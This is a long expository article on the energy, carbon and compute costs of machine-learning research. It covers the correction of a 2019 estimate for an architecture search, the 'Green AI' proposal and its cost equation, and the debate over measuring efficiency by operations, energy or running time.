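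The team then replaced the figures for an average organisation with Google's own. The work would have taken 3.6 times as many hours on P100s as on Google's TPU v2 chips and, at slightly lower power, used about 3.3 times as much energy. The data centre in Georgia had a PUE of 1.10. Its electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, so clean power had almost no effect on the result.

| | 2019 estimate | Correct model and batch size | Search as Google ran it |
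|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | P100 GPU | P100 GPU | TPU v2 |
| Chip-hours | 2,192,960 | 117,480 | 32,640 |
| Watts per chip | 189 | 189 | 208 |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Kilograms of CO₂e per kWh | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.431 |
| Energy (MWh) | 656 | 35 | 7.5 |
| Emissions (tonnes) | 284 | 15.2 | 3.2 |

The factor of 18.7 corrects a real error, and outsiders can check most of it because the training times and the size of the searched models were public. The error was easy to make because the necessary details were scattered across the original paper, as the Google team concedes. The team also calls the smaller model and batch a "small proxy task", a stand-in that takes less compute, whereas So and colleagues had written that they could find no adequate proxy. They meant that training on a fraction of the data or stopping very early had not worked, but a reader could reasonably have concluded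 that the search ran at full size.

The remaining factor of 4.7 comes from Strubell and colleagues' stated assumption of common GPUs and an average data centre, which was the more useful one for a university without TPUs. The estimate of 15.2 tonnes depends on their low power reading. Google's measurements of P100s average 271 watts, and at that power the search would emit about 22 tonnes in an average data centre, which is 13 times less than the original estimate rather than 18.7 times less.

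The 3.2 tonnes also covers only the main search. Before that search, So and colleagues compared five search methods, running each three times. Three of the methods trained every candidate for a fixed number of steps. By the published counts, these methods took about 446 million steps per run, or 4 billion over the nine runs. On the same chips and grid, those runs alone would add around 13 tonnes. The correction is sound for the main search, but it leaves out most of the project's development compute.

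### Whether the search paid for itself

The Google team also argued that it makes little sense to attribute all of a search's emissions to a single model. Engineers might run long simulations on a supercomputer to design an efficient light bulb, but nobody would add the simulations' total emissions to the footprint of every bulb. Similarly, developers run a search once for a type of problem and can then train the resulting design many times. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, estimates that this search produced about 1,300 times the emissions of training the model it found.

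The team's main example is Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that used the Evolved Transformer. Training Meena emitted 96.4 tonnes. The team estimated that using the Evolved Transformer had saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search for it had emitted.

That saving compares Meena with a hypothetical version built on the plain transformer, and it implies that the plain version would have emitted 50 percent more. On the translation task, where the team measured both designs, the Evolved Transformer used 25 percent less energy, so the plain one used 33 percent more. At that rate, Meena saved about 32 tonnes, which is still ten times the emissions of the main search and would offset the nine comparison runs as well.

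Whether the search saves energy overall depends heavily on the size of the model that reuses the design. Training the translation model on TPUs takes 40 kilowatt-hours with the plain transformer and 30 with the evolved one. At a saving of 10 kilowatt-hours per run, recovering the 7.5 megawatt-hours used in the search would take 750 runs. Patterson and colleagues write that a search is a net gain if people train the discovered model "more than a few times", which is true for models on the scale of Meena but not for the translation task used in the search.

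Reuse also requires the design to work elsewhere, and the evidence that it does is mixed. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues, most of them also at Google, rebuilt dozens of proposed improvements to the transformer in one code base. Most gave no meaningful benefit. The Evolved Transformer trained more slowly than the plain design (3.09 steps per second against 3.50) and ended with a slightly worse loss (1.863 against 1.838). It did better on a set of language-understanding tasks but much worse on summarising news articles.

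Narang and colleagues gave nearly every design the same hyperparameters, which may have hurt this design's results, since So and colleagues had found that it preferred a different learning-rate schedule. But a design that needs its own tuning also takes more compute to reuse. The problem persists with newer designs. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tests 20 later modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two showed a gain that passed a strict statistical test, and one of them failed to train stably at 3 billion.

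The argument also leaves out searches that find nothing worth reusing. These use energy and save none, so the net saving from architecture search is the energy saved by the successful searches minus the energy used by all of them. Patterson and colleagues think the net saving is probably positive, because people reuse some of the discovered designs hundreds or thousands of times. As evidence, their 2021 paper mentions that developers had copied the code of one family of image models more than 4,000 times, though copying code is not the same as training a model with it. They also acknowledge that the literature rarely if ever gives the total energy used to develop a model, which rules out a comparison with other searches. The search behind Meena saved far more energy than it used, but nobody has the figures to say how often that happens.

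### Agreement on measuring and reporting

Strubell answered the correction in a Twitter thread replying to criticism from Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher and co-author of the 2021 and 2022 papers. Strubell accepted that Google's figures were "technically more correct", but attributed this mainly to proprietary information, such as the data centre's carbon intensity. Strubell considered the original estimates reasonable for a graduate student working from public sources in 2019, and objected that much more senior researchers kept returning to an old number when newer and far larger models deserved attention. Strubell had worked part-time at Google from 2020 and wrote that dealings with Dean and Patterson had contributed to the decision to leave.

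The reply explains only part of the discrepancy. Carbon intensity made almost no difference, and the largest factor was a misreading of a published paper. But Strubell is right that no one outside Google could have calculated the exact figure, and Patterson and colleagues call the faulty estimates "understandable" for that reason.

Strubell and colleagues wanted papers to report the tuning done before the final run. The Google team agreed that the final run does not reflect the total compute used, but saw no way for readers to verify claims about preliminary experiments. It suggested starting with the final run, described in enough detail for others to check, and perhaps developing rules of thumb for the rest. For the 2018 grammar model, a report on the final run alone would have covered 39 of the estimated 78,468 pounds of emissions.

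Because of the confusion over the search, the Google team recommended that researchers measure and publish their own energy use and emissions instead of leaving others to estimate them afterwards. It also agreed with Strubell and colleagues that authors should state how many processors they used and for how long. Few developers of large models do all of this. Of the 14 companies scored in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only IBM and Writer disclose the compute for the final run, the compute including research and development, and the energy for the final run.

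## The Green AI proposal of 2019 and 2020

In July 2019 Schwartz and three colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle treated the carbon estimates of Strubell and colleagues as one sign of a wider problem. AI researchers were competing for "state-of-the-art" results, meaning higher accuracy on a benchmark than any previously reported. Leaderboards typically showed accuracy but not the compute used to achieve it. Schwartz and colleagues wanted efficiency to become a common criterion for judging papers, so that any "inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write papers good enough for the leading conferences. They published the argument first as a preprint and then, in revised form, in a journal in 2020.

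### Red AI and Green AI

"Green AI" (2019) defines Red AI as research that seeks state-of-the-art accuracy through massive computation, in effect "buying" stronger results. The 2020 version adds that such research disregards the cost, so massive computation alone no longer makes a project red.

The definition of Green AI changed between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint defines it as research that yields new results "without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it". The journal version defines it as research that yields new results while "taking into account the computational cost, encouraging a reduction in resources spent". The first definition rules out any increase in computation, but the preprint doesn't give a baseline for measuring one. It would also exclude some useful work. The 2025 comparison of 11 optimizers by Wen and colleagues used a great deal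 of computation to find out which ones save computation, so it would probably fail the first definition but could meet the second. The drawback of the looser definition is that a team might meet it by discussing how much computation it uses without using any less.

### What 60 conference papers aimed for

To show how common Red AI was, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences: ACL 2018 (language), NeurIPS 2018 (general machine learning) and CVPR 2019 (computer vision). They recorded whether each paper's main claimed contribution was better accuracy, better efficiency, both or something else. Accuracy was a target in 90 percent of the ACL papers, 80 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 75 percent of the CVPR papers. Efficiency was a target in only 10 percent of the ACL papers and 20 percent of the CVPR papers.

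The sample is small. The percentages suggest 20 papers from each conference. If so, the ACL figure represents 18 papers and has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 68 to 99 percent. NeurIPS also fits the argument less well than the other two conferences. According to a footnote, 55 percent of its papers included theoretical results on how fast a method improves with more examples or steps, which the authors accept as a form of efficiency.

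Later studies used larger samples and asked slightly different questions. *Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022) classified the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021 and found that 17.8 percent contributed something on efficiency, more than on fairness, interpretability or coverage of several languages. Another 2021 conference had a separate track for efficient methods, but ACL did not. Almost 39 percent of the ACL papers evaluated their methods using only accuracy or F1, a related score.

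In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) analyzed 100 highly cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences sentence by sentence. Of these papers, 96 percent presented performance as desirable and 84 percent presented efficiency as desirable. This shows that machine-learning researchers cared at least somewhat about efficiency. It is consistent with the 60-paper survey, because researchers can praise a method's speed in passing while basing their main claim on accuracy.

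Not all fields of computer science share this emphasis on accuracy. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, novelty and methods that work in many settings, while those in computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency along with performance.

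### The cost equation

Schwartz and colleagues express the cost of a machine-learning result as a product of three factors:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

R is the result, E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so doubling E, D or H doubles the cost.

E depends mostly on the size of the model. BERT-large, a Google language model with about 350 million parameters, took four days to train on 64 TPU chips. Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the institute where "Green AI" was written, took two weeks on 256 chips, or 14 times as much chip time.

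D, the size of the training data, was growing even faster. BERT-large was trained on 3 billion word pieces in 2018, and its successor XLNet on 32 billion a year later. By the time the journal version appeared, Google had trained its T5 model on about a trillion. Large data sets are a burden even before training starts. One month's release of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, took up 242 terabytes in 2019.

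"Green AI" illustrates H, the number of hyperparameter experiments, with the 12,800 networks in Zoph and Le's architecture search and the 1,500 settings that Melis and colleagues tried for the LSTM. It describes the LSTM result as valuable but says that exploring the LSTM's competitors as fully would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

The six-operations rule of Kaplan and colleagues, published after the preprint, converts the proportion into a number of operations. Suppose a researcher trains a model with 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. Each token takes about 6 × 10⁸ operations (E), and there are 10⁹ tokens (D), so one run takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the researcher runs 200 trials (H) and reports the best one, the trials together take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A paper that reports compute for only the final run accounts for 0.5 percent of that total.

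### Where the equation goes wrong

"Green AI" calls its cost equation a simplification. The equation leaves out the number of passes through the training data, so a second pass doubles the cost without changing D, the size of the dataset. The paper also notes that hyperparameters can change E, the cost of processing one example. When a researcher tries networks of several sizes, for instance, each size has its own E.

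Trials often differ in length too, because researchers stop weak ones early or tune on part of the data. Someone who knows only the number of trials and the compute used by the final run may therefore greatly overestimate the total. The table applies three tuning procedures to the example model. In the third, 256 trials each start with 1/256 of the data. The best quarter restart with four times as much, and this repeats until one trial uses all the data. Each of the five rounds uses as much compute as one full run.

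| Tuning procedure | Number of trials × cost of final run | Actual operations | Share used by final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 full trials | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.5% |
| 200 trials on a tenth of the data, then one full run | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8% |
| 256 trials, keeping the best quarter each time | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 20% |

Multiplying the number of jobs by the GPU-hours needed to train the model once can overestimate a project's total compute. Strubell and colleagues' logs for their 2018 grammar model show 4,789 jobs that used 239,942 GPU-hours in total. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, so the estimate would be about 575,000 GPU-hours, or 2.4 times the actual total. The estimate is too high because the average job took only 50 GPU-hours.

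Multiplying the number of experiments by the compute used in a typical one can also underestimate the total, because when run lengths vary widely, a few long runs can make up much of it. *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites figures from Facebook's research cluster, where half of the training experiments took no more than 1.5 GPU-days and 99 percent took no more than 24.

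The three factors are not independent. Under the common standard of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, so each run takes 100 times as much compute. The equation is still correct, but "linear" is a misleading description of how compute grows with model size.

None of this affects the main request in "Green AI", which was to report the total work done in all the tuning experiments. A researcher who adds up the operations in each trial doesn't need to assume that the trials were alike. The equation is more useful for explaining why compute multiplies than for estimating it from outside the project.

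### Diminishing returns

Schwartz and colleagues argue that increasing any of the three factors brings diminishing returns. They describe performance as growing at best logarithmically with model size, so equal gains in accuracy require multiplying the size repeatedly. In image recognition, for example, the ResNeXt network used almost 35 percent more operations per image than the earlier ResNet and was 0.5 percentage points more accurate. Because those two networks also differ in design, the authors also compare ResNets with different numbers of layers, and find the same pattern.

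"Green AI" reproduces a graph of the effect of more training data from researchers at Facebook, who trained an image classifier on up to 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The classifier's accuracy rose linearly as the number of pictures grew exponentially.

The evidence on the number of trials is much thinner, and the authors acknowledge that researchers have studied this factor less. The preprint cites one source for a logarithmic relation, *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the Green AI proposal. In their first experiment, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials for each of two text classifiers on a small sentiment task, then calculated the best score a researcher could expect from any smaller number of trials. The resulting curve must flatten as it approaches 50 trials because it can't rise above the best score among them. Dodge and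 colleagues point this out and make no claim about larger budgets.

Random search is nevertheless certain to have diminishing returns. After n trials, the chance that the next one will be the best so far is 1 in n + 1 (ignoring ties), and the average improvement from each further trial shrinks. How fast it shrinks depends on how the scores are spread. In a logarithmic relation, every tenfold increase in trials would add the same amount, but in the earlier bell-curve example each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Researchers therefore have no general rule for when to stop, and the reruns of published comparisons showed that even a small, late gain can change which method scores best.

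### What the authors asked for

"Green AI" mainly asked researchers to report the total number of floating-point operations behind a result, including those used for tuning. Schwartz and colleagues preferred this count to carbon emissions, electricity use, running time or the number of parameters because they wanted to compare models developed on different hardware fairly. They also asked developers of neural-network software to build the counting into their tools.

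"Green AI" also recommended showing how accuracy changes with the budget. Someone with a tenth of the resources can use a curve of expected score against tuning budget to choose a method, which a single figure for the best model doesn't allow. The paper suggested a similar curve for data, for instance by training a language model on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. The three smaller runs together use 1.11 billion tokens, so they add about 11 percent to the compute needed for the largest one. Another team could compare its method at 10 million tokens using a thousandth of the compute of the full run.

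"Green AI" also asked conferences to recognise efficiency as an official type of contribution, and reviewers to value papers that improve it without setting a new record for accuracy. It suggested that unusually efficient code deserved credit too. It encouraged organisations to keep releasing trained models so that others need not train their own, and recommended stopping trials early when they are clearly doing badly.

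### Concessions and revisions

Schwartz and colleagues described Green AI as an "option not an exclusive mandate". They wrote that Red AI had made valuable contributions, that larger budgets were still producing better models, though with diminishing returns, and that testing the limits of model size, data and tuning was valuable. But they objected that this kind of work had become too dominant.

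The journal version of "Green AI" goes further, calling Red AI "extremely valuable" and proposing to add green ideas to it, such as more efficient training methods. It also suggests that rising prices might eventually force even well-funded researchers to develop cheaper methods.

In 2020, "Green AI" also conceded that the compute used for Red AI can sometimes be spread over many later projects, because they may reuse a trained model. In the example above, the 200 trials took 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Spread over 1,000 projects, that is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ each, a fifth of what each project would need to train the model once. The Google team later made the same argument about architecture search. Both arguments face the same difficulty, because nobody knows at publication how many projects will reuse a model, and most models trained during tuning are never used again.

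The journal version of "Green AI" is also more cautious about counting operations. It changes the preprint's description of the count from "strongly correlated" with running time to "often correlated". It adds that communication between a computer's components uses energy that the count leaves out, so the count doesn't always match running time or energy use. It still says that the number of operations is tied to the energy consumed, which fits poorly with that limitation.

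Some changes softened the proposal, but at least one made it more demanding. The preprint mentions the operations for "the final reported number" when it introduces the request for curves. In the same place, the journal version asks for the operations behind each term of the equation, which would show the amount of tuning separately.

### Fair comparison, access and the environment

The proposal aims to let readers compare methods fairly, let people with small budgets take part in research, and reduce the damage AI does to the environment. "Green AI" presents efficiency as a way to serve all three aims, but each requires different information and sometimes different action.

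To compare methods fairly, readers need to know how many trials, or how much compute, each method received, including the baseline. The total doesn't have to be low. A team that cuts its search from 200 trials per method to five saves 97.5 percent of the computation and makes the experiment easier for others to repeat, but it may no longer be able to tell which method is better. Lucic and colleagues had this problem when comparing image generators with limited compute.

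Whether a researcher can run an experiment at all depends partly on how much memory it needs and how many chips it needs at once. Schwartz and colleagues note that researchers could not reproduce the best BERT-large results on a single GPU. A count of operations would not reveal this limit, and they list memory use among the factors it leaves out. Releasing a trained model helps people who could never have trained it, but does not show whether the original comparison was fair.

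Access also depends on whether inexpensive work gets attention, and there is some evidence that it does. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) ranked papers from three leading language-processing conferences by the peak speed of the GPUs they reported. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth had 84 to 90 percent of total GPU capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Of the papers in that top fifth, 14.5 percent were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1 percent of the others. A large budget therefore helps, but most highly cited papers had a smaller one. The study can't show how many researchers failed to publish for lack of hardware, because it includes only accepted papers whose authors described their GPUs.

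Environmental impact depends on total energy use and the carbon intensity of the electricity. By Lacoste and colleagues' figures, moving a training run from Iowa to Quebec would cut its emissions by 97 percent without changing the number of operations, the fairness of the comparison or the hardware a small laboratory would need. Emissions also depend on how often people use a model after its release, which the cost equation doesn't include.

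More research on efficiency doesn't necessarily advance the second and third aims. Birhane and colleagues studied highly cited papers and found that, of those that presented efficiency as a merit, only 15 percent also presented low resource needs as one. Many of the efficiency papers offered evidence that an efficient method made it possible to scale up, but none offered evidence that it could help groups with few resources or reduce emissions. Such a paper could still count as a contribution to efficiency by the standard of the 60-paper survey.

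### Uptake of the name and of the requests

Research under the name Green AI grew quickly. Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Green AI*, found 98 relevant papers up to July 2022, 76 percent of them from 2020 or later. The number per year rose from 7 in 2019 to 20 in 2020. Some of this growth may reflect the spread of the label, because the search began with titles containing "green" or a form of "sustainable". Engineers had long worked on efficient models for phones and cars without using those terms.

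Tuning was the subject of 18 of the 98 papers, making it the second most common topic after monitoring energy use and emissions, which was the subject of 28. Most of the tuning papers tried to find good hyperparameters in fewer trials. Half of all the papers dealt only with training, and 17 dealt only with using trained models. Fewer than a quarter had an author from industry, and 15 made a software tool available.

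Evidence of actual savings was limited. Only 27 papers stated a percentage, and 17 of those reported saving at least half, mostly in a field where laboratory experiments are the norm. The highest figure in the review, 115 percent, is impossible as a share of the energy originally used. It may be relative to the lower consumption after the change, in which case the saving was about 53 percent of the original.

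As the name spread, its meaning shifted towards the environment. Verdecchia and colleagues found that 81 of the papers treated Green AI as energy efficiency, 20 considered carbon and 9 considered wider ecological effects. They proposed a definition that also covers the use of AI to protect nature, which Schwartz and colleagues had treated as a separate subject. Rojahn and Grum (2025), in a review of 103 studies also titled *Green AI*, call the 2020 definition the "definitional anchor" of the field and list eight later ones. The earliest, from 2021, keeps the preprint's condition that costs should not increase. Most of the others refer to energy, carbon or environmental harm. One of the eight mentions inclusiveness, and none mentions fair comparison between methods.

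Some accounts now attribute the newer meaning to the original proposal. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (Garrab, Boughriou and Ben Sassi, 2026), for example, cites it for the view that Red AI involves reliance on non-renewable energy. Neither version of the proposal defines Red AI that way. Under both, a project that ran 10,000 undisclosed trials on hydropower could still count as Red AI.

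Reporting has improved, but mostly for hardware. Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 language-processing papers and found that the share that gave both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2025. Readers also need the running time to calculate how much computation was used. Over the same period, the median GPU capability among papers that gave enough detail rose almost 14-fold.

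Researchers report efficiency unevenly across benchmarks. In October 2023, Zhou and colleagues counted the measures listed for 20 vision and language benchmarks on Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Ten of the benchmarks had no efficiency figures. ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers, had 480 results with an efficiency figure and 931 with an accuracy figure. The other 19 benchmarks combined had 136 and 1,731, a ratio of about 8 percent. The efficiency measures were mainly operations, running time and number of parameters. These usually describe a single model, so even on ImageNet a reader would rarely learn how many trials it took to find that model.

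## Operations, energy or time: the dispute over what to measure

Which of two models is more efficient can depend on the measure. Since Schwartz and colleagues asked researchers to report the number of operations, several groups have found models that need fewer operations than others but run more slowly or use more electricity.

### Why Schwartz and colleagues chose operations

Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure that would stay the same across laboratories, years and machines. Carbon emissions don't meet this standard, even though environmental policy aims to reduce them. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* that an experiment run by day in California emits about two-thirds as much as one run at night, because much of the state's renewable power is solar. Electricity use doesn't depend on the grid, and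 GPUs often report their own power draw, but a newer chip can lower electricity use without any change to the model. Running time also depends on the chip, and on the number of processor cores and whatever else the machine is doing.

The number of parameters in a model is the same on every machine and roughly indicates how much memory the model needs. It does not determine the number of operations, because some designs use each parameter once per input and others use it many times. The image classifier AlexNet has more parameters than the later ResNet but needs far fewer operations.

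*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme case. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model does words. With patches 64 pixels wide, one such model has 95.3 million parameters and needs 0.93 billion operations per image. With patches 8 pixels wide, it has only 86.5 million parameters but needs 78.54 billion operations, 84 times as many.

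Operation counts avoid most of these problems because a researcher can calculate them from the model's design, whatever the hardware. They still depend on the code, since two implementations of the same model can do very different amounts of work.

### Operations and electricity

Henderson and colleagues tested whether the number of operations predicts energy use. They built experiment-impact-tracker, a tool that reads the power draw of the GPU, main processor and memory while an experiment runs. They used it to measure nine families of image classifiers, running each model 50,000 times on a single image and repeating the test with four random seeds.

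Across all the designs, the number of operations accounted for only 8.3 percent of the variation in energy (R² = 0.083) and 0.5 percent in running time. But among different-sized versions of VGG, a family of classifiers built from the same kinds of layer, it accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in energy.

Fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patterson and colleagues give 0.21 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit operation and 1,300 picojoules for one access to main memory, about 6,000 times as much. They conclude that the operation count is "not a good metric" and advise researchers to focus on reducing memory accesses.

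Their figures make it easy to construct an example in which the model with fewer operations uses more energy. Suppose two models classify an image on the same chip. Model B needs half as many operations as model A but twice as many memory accesses, perhaps because it has many small layers and stores the output of each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| Memory accesses | 1 million | 2 million |
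| Energy for operations (millijoules) | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Energy for memory (millijoules) | 1.30 | 2.60 |
| Total (millijoules) | 2.14 | 3.02 |

Model B is twice as efficient as model A when measured by operations, but it uses 41 percent more energy. It would use less energy than model A only if it made fewer than about 1.32 million memory accesses.

Differences between chips can produce an even larger reversal. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* reports that training took 1.03 × 10¹⁹ operations for the Evolved Transformer and 1.61 × 10¹⁹ for the larger standard transformer. Yet the Evolved Transformer used more energy, 185 kilowatt-hours on P100 GPUs compared with 40 kilowatt-hours for the standard transformer on Google's TPU v2 chips. Schwartz and colleagues would take this as a reason to count operations, because they wanted to compare models rather than chips. But the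 saving in operations overstates the saving in energy even on the same hardware, since on P100s the Evolved Transformer needed 36 percent fewer operations than the standard one but used only 16 percent less energy.

The same paper also has figures that support using operations as the measure. It gives the total operations and energy for training five large language models, and the last column of this table is calculated from those totals.

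| Model | Chip | Operations | Energy (MWh) | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | TPU v3 | 1.33 × 10²² | 24.1 | 6.5 |
| T5 | TPU v3 | 4.05 × 10²² | 85.7 | 7.6 |
| Switch Transformer | TPU v3 | 8.22 × 10²² | 179 | 7.8 |
| Meena | TPU v3 | 1.12 × 10²³ | 232 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3 | V100 GPU | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1,287 | 14.8 |

The five models rank in the same order by operations as by energy. Among the four trained on TPU v3 chips, energy per operation varied by only 20 percent, although the number of operations varied more than eightfold. GPT-3, which was trained on a different chip, used about twice as much energy per operation.

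At 0.21 picojoules per operation, arithmetic would account for about 3 percent of the energy in the four TPU runs. The operation count still tracks energy use in those runs, probably because memory traffic and other overheads grow roughly in proportion to the arithmetic when a large training run keeps the chips busy. Henderson and colleagues ran one image at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Their result is therefore weak evidence against using operations to compare large training runs on the same type of chip.

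### Rankings that depend on the measure

Dehghani and colleagues compared three kinds of transformer by number of parameters, operations and throughput (the number of examples processed per second). In a standard transformer, each layer has its own parameters. A Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters at every layer, so it has fewer parameters than a standard model of the same depth and width but performs as many operations. A Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token goes through only one of them, so the model has very many parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token.

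The Universal Transformer was among the best models when Dehghani and colleagues plotted quality against parameters, but it looked inefficient when they plotted quality against operations. The Switch Transformer did poorly on the first graph and very well on the second. A team could therefore make either design look efficient by publishing only the graph that favors it.

They also enlarged a small Vision Transformer in two ways, by adding layers and by widening each layer. The table shows four of the resulting models.

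| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Milliseconds per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, 32 layers | 65.0 | 2.98 | 0.43 | 58.8 |
| Deep, 48 layers | 93.4 | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8 |
| Wide, 12 layers | 101.5 | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3 |
| Wider, 12 layers | 173.1 | 7.80 | 0.68 | 63.3 |

The 32-layer model needs 33 percent fewer operations than the first wide model and is slightly more accurate, but it takes 23 percent longer per image. The 48-layer model needs almost exactly as many operations as that wide model but takes 83 percent longer. A chip can do many of the calculations within a layer at once, but it has to finish one layer before it starts the next.

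Dehghani and colleagues left the other hyperparameters at their default values. A half-point difference in accuracy might therefore disappear with tuning, but the differences in speed come from the designs.

Researchers often try to make a comparison fair by giving both models the same number of parameters or operations, but this can put one of them at a disadvantage. ByT5, a language model that reads text byte by byte, doesn't need the large table of word pieces that other models store, so its developers made up for the missing parameters by enlarging the rest of the network. The added layers needed far more computation than the table would have, which made ByT5 much slower than other models with the same number of parameters.

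Matching operations caused a different problem in the paper on Perceiver IO, a general-purpose model. To match the two models' computation, the paper shrank BERT to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting comparisons matched in several ways when no single one is fair.

Making operations the official measure could also encourage researchers to optimise for the count alone. The EfficientNet image classifiers came from an architecture search that aimed for few operations, and they are very accurate for the number they use. But on a V100 GPU, they process images more slowly than two other families of classifier with similar operation counts.

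### Training time as a target

Training time seems harder to manipulate, but Dehghani and colleagues warn that it would lose its meaning if it became the main target. It depends on the training recipe as well as the model's design, and a researcher can choose hyperparameters that give good results early but worse results later. They show this with a large ResNet trained on 300 million images. Reducing the learning rate early got the model to high accuracy sooner, but a longer schedule ended well ahead. Lower weight decay also sped up the early stages but led to a worse final model.

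For the same reason, they reject the common claim that a new method performs almost as well as an old one with far less training computation. Suppose the old method reaches 80.0 percent accuracy after 100 GPU-hours and the new one reaches 79.5 percent after 20. The new method appears to save 80 percent of the computation for half a point of accuracy. But the old method's developers may have tuned it only for accuracy and not for training time, in which case the comparison again uses an untuned baseline. With a shorter schedule and a suitable learning rate, the old method might reach 79.7 percent in the same 20 hours, and the new method would then have no advantage.

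According to Dehghani and colleagues, the only meaningful claim about training resources is that a method reaches higher accuracy while using less in total. This test is stricter, but a method can still pass it because the baseline was poorly tuned. A safer comparison would tune both methods separately at each of several budgets, which takes more computation than either headline figure indicates.

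Competitions can fix the model and the target accuracy, as the MLPerf benchmark does, and then compare how quickly entrants reach that accuracy. The results apply only to that model and target. A method that reaches 75 percent accuracy twice as fast as another might take longer to reach 76 percent, or never reach it.

### Fewer operations without more speed

Software can also prevent a model with fewer operations from running faster. Researchers usually write neural networks in a framework such as PyTorch, which uses the computer's main processor to send each step to the GPU. In *The Framework Tax* (2023), Fernandez, Kahn, Strubell and colleagues timed trained models on seven types of NVIDIA GPU. With small inputs, the GPU often finished a step before the next instruction arrived, so the running time depended on the number of steps and hardly at all on the amount of arithmetic.

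For example, BERT took 13.6 milliseconds to process one text of 128 tokens. It took 13.4 milliseconds to process four such texts together, or one text four times as long. A version with layers twice as wide, which does roughly four times as much arithmetic, also took 13.4 milliseconds.

The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the network. It needs 42 percent fewer multiply-add operations than BERT for similar accuracy and trains 33 percent faster. But the shortening adds steps, and in use the model was slower than BERT at both small and large batch sizes. Faster chips didn't necessarily help either. BERT processed a single text more slowly on an A100 GPU than on the older V100, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high. Changing the software helped more, with ONNX Runtime, which prepares the whole network in advance, running on average 71 percent faster than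 PyTorch on single inputs.

Operation counts also don't reflect the effect of reduced precision. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 usually saves time because the chip has less data to move, but the number of operations stays the same. Fernandez and colleagues got the expected speedup with large batches, but with small ones, the delay in sending instructions limited the speed at either precision.

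Operation counts tend to exaggerate the savings from sparse models. If many of a network's parameters are zero, a computer can in principle skip the operations that use them. But current chips handle scattered zeros inefficiently, and Dehghani and colleagues report that large theoretical savings don't produce equally large speedups. Mixture-of-experts models also spend time directing tokens to the right experts. Even so, training GShard and the Switch Transformer, both mixture-of-experts models, took about as much energy per operation as training the dense models T5 and Meena, so sparsity doesn't always greatly increase the energy used per operation.

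Fernandez and colleagues measured how long trained models take to run, and they warn that their results may not apply to power consumption. They didn't study training, where larger batches usually hide the software delay. Their findings are therefore a strong argument against using operation counts to predict a model's response time, but have little bearing on using those counts to total a research project's computation.

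### The accuracy of calculators and energy tools

Of 100 papers that Henderson and colleagues sampled from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one measured energy and none gave carbon emissions, so readers usually have to estimate both. Forty-five of the papers gave the running time and 46 gave the hardware.

"Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training" compared estimates from two online calculators with emissions figures based on measured power. The ML Emissions Calculator, from Lacoste and colleagues, gave estimates between 0.53 and 1.64 times those figures. Its average ratio was 0.92, so it was close to correct on average but unreliable for any one model. Green Algorithms tended to be too high, with ratios between 0.91 and 2.42 and an average of 1.48. Some of the error came from location, because the Google team had to pick the nearest region each calculator offered.

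Estimates based on rated performance can even reverse a comparison between chips. By its specifications, the V100 GPU does 1.5 times as much work per watt as Google's TPU v3. In the team's measurements on large language models, the TPU v3 did twice as much work per watt as the V100. Google designs the TPU and so has an interest in this result, though OpenAI supplied the measurements for GPT-3 on the V100.

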